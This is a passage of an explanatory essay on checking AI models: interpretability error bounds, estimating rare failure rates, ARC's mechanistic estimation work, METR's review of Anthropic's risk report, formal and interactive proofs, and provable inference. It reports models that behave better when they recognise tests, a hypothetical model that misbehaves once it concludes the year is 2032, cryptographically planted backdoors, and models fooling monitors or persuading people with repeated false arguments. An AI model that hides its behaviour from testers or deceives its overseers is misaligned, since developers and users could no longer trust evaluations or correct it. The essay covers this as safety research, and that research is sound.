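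The second head might still be stable even though the proof failed. The allowed changes are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even changes two to four times as large would be only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word or word fragment. For heads in later layers, they estimate part of the error from samples and add a safety margin, so those results are not strict proofs.

If a circuit is too complicated for a verifier, researchers can check a simpler description of it instead. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) distinguishes checking the circuit from checking the description, because a proof about the description applies to the circuit only if someone also proves that the two match. Attribution graphs have the same problem on a larger scale, since they describe a replacement network rather than the original model.

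Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the gap between a language model and its replacement. They first tested whether the features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders stay stable when one word in a sentence is swapped for a synonym. In five small language models, they compared the 20 most active features before and after the swap. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

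The lowest overlap in any layer ranged from 0.27 for GPT-2's autoencoder to 0.70 for its transcoder, which means that about 8 to 17 of the 20 features stayed the same. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the lowest overlap was 0.05, or about two features. In one example, the features described growing a pathogen, but after a synonym replaced one word, they described workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on these features would have refused the first request and allowed the second.

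The language model may itself react to a change in wording, so unstable features do not necessarily mean that the replacement network is unfaithful. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed the predicted next word 21% of the time. Stable features are not enough to show faithfulness either, because a replacement network that always showed the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap but reveal nothing about the language model.

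Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure faithfulness directly. For a transcoder, they look for the smallest δ for which they can prove that

‖MLP(h) − transcoder(h)‖ ≤ δ for every h in a set H

where H is a region around the activations for a sentence and its variants, and ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any single entry. They give the verifier both networks side by side, much as Hadad and colleagues do. A search for bad cases gives a lower limit on δ, so they can tell how much of a large bound is due to the verifier being too cautious.

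For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven bound on the error was typically below 1. Altering the sentences changed the model's own activations by about as much, so an error of that size could hide the changes an auditor wants to see. In later layers, both the bounds and the bad cases found by the search were worse, so the replacement networks really are less faithful there.

The researchers then trained the autoencoder at layer 6 to reduce its largest possible error across the whole region, not just its error on ordinary text. This lowered the proven bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 for every activation in the region. The researchers attribute this mostly to GPT-2 itself, which is not very robust to changes within the region.

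These results apply to one layer at a time. To combine them, the researchers would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies inside the region they checked for the next. They currently build each region from the activations of sample sentences, so an untested combination of synonyms could produce activations outside it. At layer 6 the region is about five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen the error bound and require a larger region at the next layer. Tracking the full range of inputs through the attention and MLP layers instead would often produce ranges too wide to be useful. The researchers suggest retraining the language model itself to make it more robust, but have not yet done so.

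### When a readable part gives a guarantee

A readable part of a network gives a guarantee only if someone can bound the effect of everything else over the same inputs, and can state the desired property in terms of that part. In the simplest case, the network's output f(x) is the sum of a readable part g(x) and a remainder r(x). To prove that f(x) never exceeds a limit c on a set of inputs X, it is enough to show that

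g(x) ≤ c − δ and |r(x)| ≤ δ for every x in X

In the network with 30 pairs and stray weights, g is the sum of the 30 distances, which is at most 30, and δ is 3.48. The engineer can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 33.48. This method can't prove that the output stays below 31, even though the stray weights typically change it by only about 0.02.

The bound on the remainder has to cover every input in X, not just the ones someone has tried. The altimeter program that returns zero for the readings 4,721 and 88 matches plain subtraction on every other pair, so its remainder is zero everywhere except on that pair, where it is 4,633. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder with a low average error could still have a large error on rare inputs.

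Even a perfect replacement network is not enough if nobody can express the property in terms of its features. Suppose δ were zero in every layer, and an auditor wanted to prove that a model never helps anyone grow a pathogen. To use a feature labelled "pathogen" in the proof, the auditor would have to show that the model cannot give dangerous help while this feature is inactive, which requires a precise definition of dangerous help. The networks that find the largest of four numbers don't have this problem because the right answer has an exact definition.

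Even when a verifier can bound the remainder, using the explanation can take less work than having the verifier check the whole network. In the example with 30 pairs, the distances need a careful analysis of cases, and the explanation cuts the number of cases from a billion to 60. The stray weights need only a crude bound, which takes a few additions. An explanation is therefore most useful when it covers so much of the network's behaviour that a crude bound on the rest is good enough. In large networks the crude bounds grow from layer to layer, so some researchers have stopped trying to bound the worst case and try to estimate the remainder's typical effect instead.

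## Estimating how often a model will fail

The easiest way to find out how a model typically behaves is to run it many times and count its failures. If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the model passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The bound for the self-driving car with a million miles without a failure came from the same calculation.

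Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 10,000 requests and finds no harmful answers. The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is then 3 in 10,000. If customers then make a billion requests, a rate at that bound would produce about 300,000 harmful answers. The true number could be zero, but the company would need about three billion tests with no harmful answers to lower the bound to one in a billion.

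### When a clean record misleads

The bound holds only if customers' requests resemble the tests. Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer only when three unusual details appear together, which happens in one of every ten million ordinary requests. A random set of 10,000 tests has a 0.1% chance of including such a request. But if someone discovers the combination and publishes it, the failure can quickly become common. Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that very small probabilities matter mainly because they can grow when conditions change. Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but it avoids this problem because its user adds the noise and so knows exactly which distribution the samples come from.

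The bound also depends on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. This is doubtful, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its ability to recognise tests. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspaper articles with changed dates, but a capable model might realise from other details that the articles are fake, and so behave well in every test.

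In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant faults in it that no feasible amount of testing would find.

### Deducing the rate from the structure

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an essay from 2025, proposes to deduce the failure rate from the model's structure instead of counting failures. The centre is a research group that works on the theory of AI safety. The task is to estimate

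Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

where M is the model, D is a stated distribution of inputs, and C is a rule that returns 1 if an output counts as a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) calls this low-probability estimation, and points out that random samples are almost useless when the probability is far below one in the number of samples. A tester with a million samples would almost certainly see no failures whether the rate was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

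Suppose, though, that someone examines C and finds that it returns 1 only if three conditions are all true. Each condition is true for one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The failure rate is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

A tester would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to see one failure. But a million samples are enough to see each of the three conditions about once, so three million give a rough estimate of the product of their rates. Estimating each rate to within about 10% would take a hundred times as many, which is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

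The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the failure rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The example of the two pedestrian detectors has the same problem, because both fail in fog and so their failures are not independent.

Hilton would handle the 2032 model similarly. The testers can't write one convincing article from 2032, but they can randomise the details they are unsure about, such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the articles happen to be convincing. An algorithm might then find three units inside the model that each detect one detail, and determine that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once, without needing an article that activates them all. An audience member asked why the failure rate on ordinary inputs should be a guide to the rate on more adversarial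 ones. Hilton answered that any kind of adversarial training has much the same problem, because the testers must first come up with plausible situations. The method reduces how much they have to imagine but doesn't remove that requirement.

The centre wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to read these explanations and calculate the estimate, because it thinks a full account of a neural network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Most interpretability research instead aims for a partial account that a person can understand.

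### Passing averages through a small network

A mechanistic estimate is one that someone deduces from a network's structure in this way. The centre's main method passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer, much as a verifier passes ranges. The distance network can illustrate it, with one more unit that measures how far the distance exceeds 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2
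w = ReLU(y − 1)

Suppose x1 and x2 are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. What is the average of w?

*Mean propagation* in its simplest form tracks only the average of each quantity. The average of x1 − x2 is 0, so h1, h2, y and w are all estimated as 0. These estimates are bad because the ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to 0, so its average output is above 0.

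Tracking how much each quantity varies helps. If the total going into a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of its area below a given point. The difference x1 − x2 has variance 2, so h1 and h2 each average 0.564 and y averages 1.128. If h1 and h2 were independent, the variance of y would be about 1.36. Applying the formula again gives 0.533 for w.

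But h1 and h2 are not independent. One of them is always zero, so their product is always zero, and their covariance (the average of the product minus the product of the averages) is 0 − 0.564² = −0.318. *Covariance propagation* includes this covariance, which lowers the variance of y to about 0.73 and the estimate for w to 0.408.

| What the estimate tracks | Average of w |
|---|---|
| Means only | 0 |
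| Means and variances | 0.533 |
| Means, variances and covariances | 0.408 |
| Exact answer | 0.399 |

The last estimate is within about 2% of the exact answer, and it didn't require running the network on any inputs. It isn't exact because y doesn't follow a bell curve. A distance is never negative, and large distances are more common than they would be under a bell curve with the same mean and variance.

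That hardly affects the average, but it has a large effect on rare events. Suppose a distance above 5 counts as a failure. The bell curve gives a failure rate of about 3 in a million, while the true rate is about 407 in a million. A better estimate has to track more of the distribution's cumulants, which are numbers that summarize it. The first two orders are the means and the covariances, and higher orders describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve, for example by being lopsided.

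### The matching sampling principle

The centre needed a standard for deciding whether such estimates are good enough, and chose random sampling. Its *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that, for every type of network, there is an algorithm that can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling can, if someone gives it a suitable explanation of the network. For any tolerance ε, the algorithm has to meet three requirements:

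1. It takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves with that many runs.
3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, the algorithm may take as long as 10,000 runs, and its error must be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation. The explanation can be at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights.

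The principle as it stands has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The centre therefore adds a second input to the network, called the context, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over random contexts, since a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, it means that the algorithm deduces the average from the network's structure rather than inferring it from examples. Suppose a network takes 20 bits, which gives about a million possible inputs, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Running the network on 100 inputs then gives 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate about 0.0001, because it would count the 100 known outputs as 1 but would have no structural basis for changing the estimate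 of 0 for the rest. If the output really is always 1, the centre expects that there is a short explanation of why, and the algorithm can answer 1 only after it is given that explanation.

The distinction matters for a model that hides its behaviour during tests, because the test examples really are unrepresentative, though it sounds perverse for a network that always outputs 1. As a rule of thumb, a mechanistic algorithm draws no random samples, but the centre says this isn't entirely correct. Researchers currently use their own judgement to decide which algorithms count as mechanistic.

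The centre argues that deduction should be able to keep up with sampling because a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a network takes 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, although a simple analysis suggests 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that only the first ten bits matter, and that by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, an algorithm can check all 1,024 combinations. The centre hopes that an algorithm that only matches sampling on networks with no structure would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

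An estimate can also treat anything unexplained as noise that mostly cancels out, whereas a compact proof must assume the worst case for structureless errors.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

The first experiments, in 2024, used language models with one, two or four layers and about a million parameters. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton picked an output token, such as "tree", to stand for a catastrophe, and tried to estimate how often a model would rank it first when given random text. They ran each model about a billion times to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods could use only about 100,000 runs.

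Their best method based on internal activations splits each activation vector in the last hidden layer into two parts, one along a direction tied to the chosen token and the other the remainder. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 real vectors give a million artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent, which is only roughly true.

The main alternative was importance sampling, which changes the input distribution to make the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if the new distribution makes an input 100 times more likely, a failure on that input counts as one hundredth of a failure. Importance sampling did best overall, followed by the method that recombined activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. In October 2025, Hilton still described methods that search for inputs as ahead of those that use the model's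 internals. The method that recombined activations used only the last layer, so it hardly tested the idea of explaining a whole network.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) complicates that ranking. It notes that importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. The 2024 comparison had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

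Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a collection of activation vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the chosen token, makes altered copies of them and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the vectors pass each of nine thresholds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat the recombination method on the models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer that bias, but it does little to explain why a model fails.

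### Wide networks with random weights

The centre has since turned to simpler networks that it can analyse mathematically. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks made only of ordinary layers like those in the distance network, with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Its algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K.

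Width helps because each unit adds up many small and nearly unrelated contributions, and such sums approximately follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues proved that for a network with n units per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. For small enough errors, sampling needs more computation than their best algorithm, by a factor proportional to n. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU and agreed with the predictions.

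With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient in networks with four. In networks with eight, they were less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Efficiency here is measured in arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has yet optimised the code.

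The cumulant method's advantage was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding it. With computation equivalent to 5,695 runs of the network, sampling gives little information about probabilities below one in 5,695. The cumulant method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it remained more accurate than all the alternatives down to roughly one in 50 million.

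They also trained a small network using these estimates instead of examples. It learned to imitate another random network almost as efficiently as with ordinary training. If this worked for large models, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in its training data, because the estimate would include the disaster's probability.

### Trained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so these results do not cover the trained networks people use. The centre compares the results to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts training with random weights. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

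Training can make particular high-order cumulants important. For example, a trigger that requires many units to be active together is a high-order departure from the bell curve, so an algorithm that tracks only low-order cumulants could miss it. The explanation would have to specify which high-order cumulants the algorithm should track.

In 2025, the centre described substantial progress on a very limited case, a network with one extremely wide hidden layer in which only the weights after that layer are trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work there, so the researchers approximate the network by a polynomial and list its coefficients in the explanation. They could then write the answer as an infinite sum, but could not yet calculate it efficiently unless the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. They gave no measurements. The summary of the 2026 work still presents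 trained networks as the next problem and offers only ideas for solving it.

### Whether anyone could find the explanations

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so the centre has a second version of the principle. In this version, one algorithm trains the network while another tracks the training and builds the explanation in about the same time. This would roughly double the cost of training, which the centre considers a small expense if it prevents a catastrophe. But the second algorithm probably needs a record of the training, so an outside auditor who received only the finished weights might not be able to use it.

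The centre's executive director is fairly confident that explanations exist, but much less confident that researchers can find them. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the director argues that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a calculation, and sees no reason why a network with trillions of parameters should be different in kind. The centre is also betting that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it by training, which the director gives a less than 50% chance of being true. The director gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers.

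The history of mathematics only modestly supports that bet. Mathematicians usually choose problems that look tractable, and they have sometimes needed centuries to solve them. Nobody chose the arbitrary facts in a language model for being easy to explain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the broader conjecture is bold. It would imply, for instance, that an algorithm could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two programs' strategies, without having them play.

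Even a successful estimate would not be a proof. Covariance propagation put the chance of a distance above 5 at less than a hundredth of its true value, and nothing in the calculation revealed the error. An estimate based on a false assumption of independence is wrong, whereas a verifier whose bounds are too loose only fails to prove the property. The estimation algorithm also does not have to check the explanation it receives. The centre defends this by arguing that a good method for building explanations would guarantee accuracy on average over training runs. That would be valuable, but it is weaker than a guarantee about the particular model a company is about to release.

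An estimate also needs exact definitions of the inputs and failure. The 2026 algorithm requires a formula for the input distribution, and no one has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. The centre suggests detecting failures with a system of AI models that checks each output for signs of catastrophe, but accepts that a smarter model might fool this system.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

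No developer can yet calculate the probability that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe, so developers argue from several kinds of weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes this approach to the risk that misaligned models cause serious harm. It states its conclusions in words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The company raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

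Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Four arguments are stronger than one only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised when it was being tested could mislead researchers in the alignment tests, and earlier models could have misled them in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

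In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

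The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an expert judgement of the company's argument, not a separate set of tests. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks from AI that automates research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

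Better reviews would need better methods as well as more access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. If evaluators judge the risk to be low because a model's capabilities are limited, they will have to reassess it each time a more capable model appears. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

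## Checking the answer instead of the model

Judging a whole model is difficult, but people do not always need to do it. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, so a person can take one from a system they do not trust, check it, and discard it if it is wrong.

Suppose someone asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Finding them by hand means dividing by one prime after another until the 24th, 89, works. If the model answers 89 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer, whether the model reasoned well, guessed or meant to deceive. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a millisecond, while much of the internet's encryption depends on nobody being able to recover such primes from their product. The check only rules out a wrong answer, though. An AI agent with access to the user's files could still do damage while working on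 the problem.

Sometimes the answer alone is not enough. If the model says that 8,641 has no such factors, there is nothing to multiply. But the model can add a certificate, here the number 17 and the prime factors of 8,640, which are 2, 3 and 5. Dividing 17⁸⁶⁴⁰ by 8,641 leaves a remainder of 1, but if the exponent is first divided by 2, 3 or 5, the remainder is never 1. A theorem guarantees that this happens only if 8,641 is prime. For a number this small, trying 24 primes as divisors is quicker. For a 300-digit number, a computer can still calculate the powers but could never try all the primes.

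### What a proof checker establishes

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical statement. Here is one in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, about a version of the altimeter function:

```
def gap (left right : Int) : Int :=
  if left ≥ right then left - right else right - left

theorem gap_nonneg (a b : Int) : 0 ≤ gap a b := by
  unfold gap
  split
  · omega
  · omega
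```

The theorem states that the gap is at least zero for all whole numbers a and b. The lines after "by" are the proof. They replace "gap" with its definition, split the problem into the two cases of the "if", and call omega, a built-in procedure for whole-number inequalities, on each case. Lean turns this into a complete derivation, and a small core program accepts the derivation only if every step follows. If the programmer had written "right - left" in both cases, the first call to omega would fail.

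Lean's check establishes that the theorem follows from the definitions and Lean's axioms. People still have to check that the theorem expresses what they meant, which is the specification problem again. A function that always returns zero also satisfies this theorem, so a careful engineer would ask for a proof that the gap equals the absolute difference. People also have to check any extra assumptions. If the theorem assumed both a > b and b > a, Lean would accept a proof that the gap is 7, because no pair of numbers meets both assumptions. Lean also lets users skip a step by writing "sorry", which produces a warning, so readers should look for skipped steps and added axioms.

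For software, someone must also check that the program in use matches the one in the proof. For example, Lean's integers have no size limit, but on a computer that stores whole numbers in 16 bits, a faulty reading of −10,000 and another of 30,000 would typically give a gap of −25,536, despite the theorem.

Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem runs to about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), but a reader only has to confirm that the definitions of a map and a colouring are right. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing formal proofs therefore suits language models well. If a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

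### Formal proofs written by AI in 2026

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Each proof came with a version in Lean. The theorem implies that computing a matrix's permanent, unlike its determinant, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size. A mathematician who doubts the result can let Lean check the argument, but has to confirm that the Lean definitions of VP and VNP match the standard ones.

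In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with checkable proof code. People have to check the arguments in the remaining 400 or so themselves.

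A proof checker would reject a formal proof that depended on a wrong sign. If any of the three withdrawn papers came with code that Lean had accepted, the mistake must have been in the written version or in the formal statement. Lean checks only the code, so a correct formal proof can accompany a paper that claims something else.

Progress on software has been similar, though people still have to direct the work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early version of Claude Code that completed many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert as its "project manager". A more recent example is FlashProve, an Anthropic system that proves which language model wrote a reply. Its developers stated and proved the main properties of its protocol in Lean. They also wrote a slow checking program in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only claims the theorems cover, and a fast one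 in C++ for everyday use. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the two programs agreed on every test. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, and people have to read the Lean statements to check whether they do.

### Interactive proofs

A certificate is a single message. In an interactive proof, a *verifier* can also ask the party making the claim, called the *prover*, a series of questions. The verifier here is a program that checks an answer, rather than one that analyses a network. If F(x) is the correct answer to the question x, the proof system needs two properties:

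- Completeness: an honest prover can always convince the verifier of F(x).
- Soundness: for every x and every wrong answer y, no prover can convince the verifier of y with probability above s.

The number s is the soundness error. The second condition covers provers with unlimited computing power who know exactly how the verifier works.

Randomness can make the verifier's work much easier. Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Multiplying them the usual way takes n³ multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n². For example, the correct product here ends in 50, but the prover claims 51:

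```
A = 1 2    B = 5 6    claimed C = 19 22
    3 4        7 8                43 51
```

With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the verifier misses it. At least half of all choices of r reveal any given error, so after 20 independent choices s is below one in a million. For tables with 10,000 rows, 20 checks take about 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion. The prover has to fix C before learning r, since a dishonest prover could otherwise choose an error that r doesn't reveal.

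Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that longer interactive proofs can settle any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory. But the honest prover may need an unrealistic amount of time. "Doubly efficient" proofs keep the work manageable for both the prover and the verifier, though they cover fewer problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes them for AI safety as an alternative to debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a judge.

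### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to be the prover. The model's *verifiability* is the probability that it convinces the verifier of its answer to a random question. A model with verifiability β answers correctly at least β − s of the time, where s is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Verifiability is an average over questions, but soundness holds for every question, so a user can trust an accepted answer even to an unusual one.

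In their experiment, a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3, because

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer cannot pass, so s is zero.

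| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then practice with the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

During practice, the model wrote its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted. This took four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 for the method in the last row. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the greatest common divisor. The models could also prove their answers for some pairs that need more steps than the examples showed.

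A rejected proof is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. In the second row of the table, about 97% of the answers without a valid proof were still correct. The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce both answers and proofs with a small loss of accuracy. It does not show that checking saves work, because Euclid's algorithm is so fast that the verifier could run it instead.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests using one model to solve the problem and training another to write a solution that reaches the same answer and that a verifier can check. Whether the answer is right therefore depends only on the first model.

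Amit and colleagues need a separate model and a hand-written verifier for each task. They also need valid proofs to train on, which are difficult to get for hard problems. One solution is to work backwards. For instance, a program can multiply some small primes, add 1 and keep the result if it is prime. That gives a prime p along with the factors of p − 1. Those factors are the main part of the certificate used for 8,641. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns in how the program builds its examples, rather than a method that works on other numbers.

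### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs of inference instead check whether a particular model produced a particular output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently cannot tell whether a routing service has substituted another model to save money, or whether an attacker has tampered with the text. An outside evaluator likewise cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. Dickson had raised the same problem about DNA synthesisers.

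The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. It then runs the model in whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding can give different results on different machines. Finally, a program expresses the calculation as a large set of equations and proves that they hold, using random checks similar to the check with the list r. The program computes the random numbers from a scrambled summary of what the provider has already committed to, so no live verifier has to choose them and anyone can check the proof later.

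*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that keeps only remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion, which makes the arithmetic fast. But different numbers can have the same remainder, just as 15 and 3 are the same hour on a 12-hour clock, and a dishonest provider could exploit this to change the calculation. Solberg therefore proves limits on the size of the intermediate values, so that an equation between remainders also holds for the numbers themselves.

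In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model, citing a system from 2024. Here are the costs of two systems from November, each using a single graphics processor:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) |
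| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead ratios are not directly comparable, because FlashProve compares against a fast commercial-style setup and Sable against its own whole-number version of the model. Solberg puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. That is affordable for an occasional audit but expensive if every chatbot reply needs a proof.

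The two systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text, and does not cover random sampling. If the provider cuts a reply short, the proof treats it as a complete shorter reply. Sable covers every token, the sampling and the point where the reply stops. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights. For now, it suits models whose weights are public.

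Both systems prove facts about a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top choice for the next token as the standard version only 86.3% of the time. The proof applies to the model people used only if the provider serves the whole-number version.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the work is bad, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. To keep the overall chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰ for a cheat who can try 2⁶⁴ times, Song limits each attempt's chance to about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. This takes 105 checks with σ = 0.5 and 691 with σ = 0.1. The default is 0.5, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. The default would catch a provider who switches to a much cheaper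 model for a whole reply, but not one who alters a few important words.

Even a perfect proof of inference doesn't show whether the output is right. If a model answers that the capital of Texas is Dallas, the provider can still prove that the model gave that answer. The proof is useful alongside other evidence because it lets users apply evaluators' findings about a model to the reply they received.

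### Answers without a cheap check

For most questions people ask language models, no certificate can prove the answer correct. A doctor can check that a recommended dose is within the safe range and that the drug does not interact with the patient's other medicines, but not that it will help this patient. The doctor may learn after several weeks whether it helped, but still won't know what another drug would have done. A company that follows a model's advice to enter a new market has the same difficulty, and may wait years for the result. These partial checks are worthwhile, but a model's advice can pass all of them and still be bad.

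One response is to train the verifier as well, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). This could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a checking program. But soundness then depends on what the verifier has learned, so it is no longer proved for every possible prover.

Another option is to let a person question the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, while people make mistakes. Earlier work by the same researchers assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds of questions. If a person misses a false claim 30% of the time, the claim survives five independent rounds only 0.24% of the time. But if an argument that fools the person in the first round also fools them in every later one, the claim survives 30% of the time. A capable model would probably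 repeat what works, so independence is a poor assumption when the model is trying to persuade.

### Whether checkable predictions support the others

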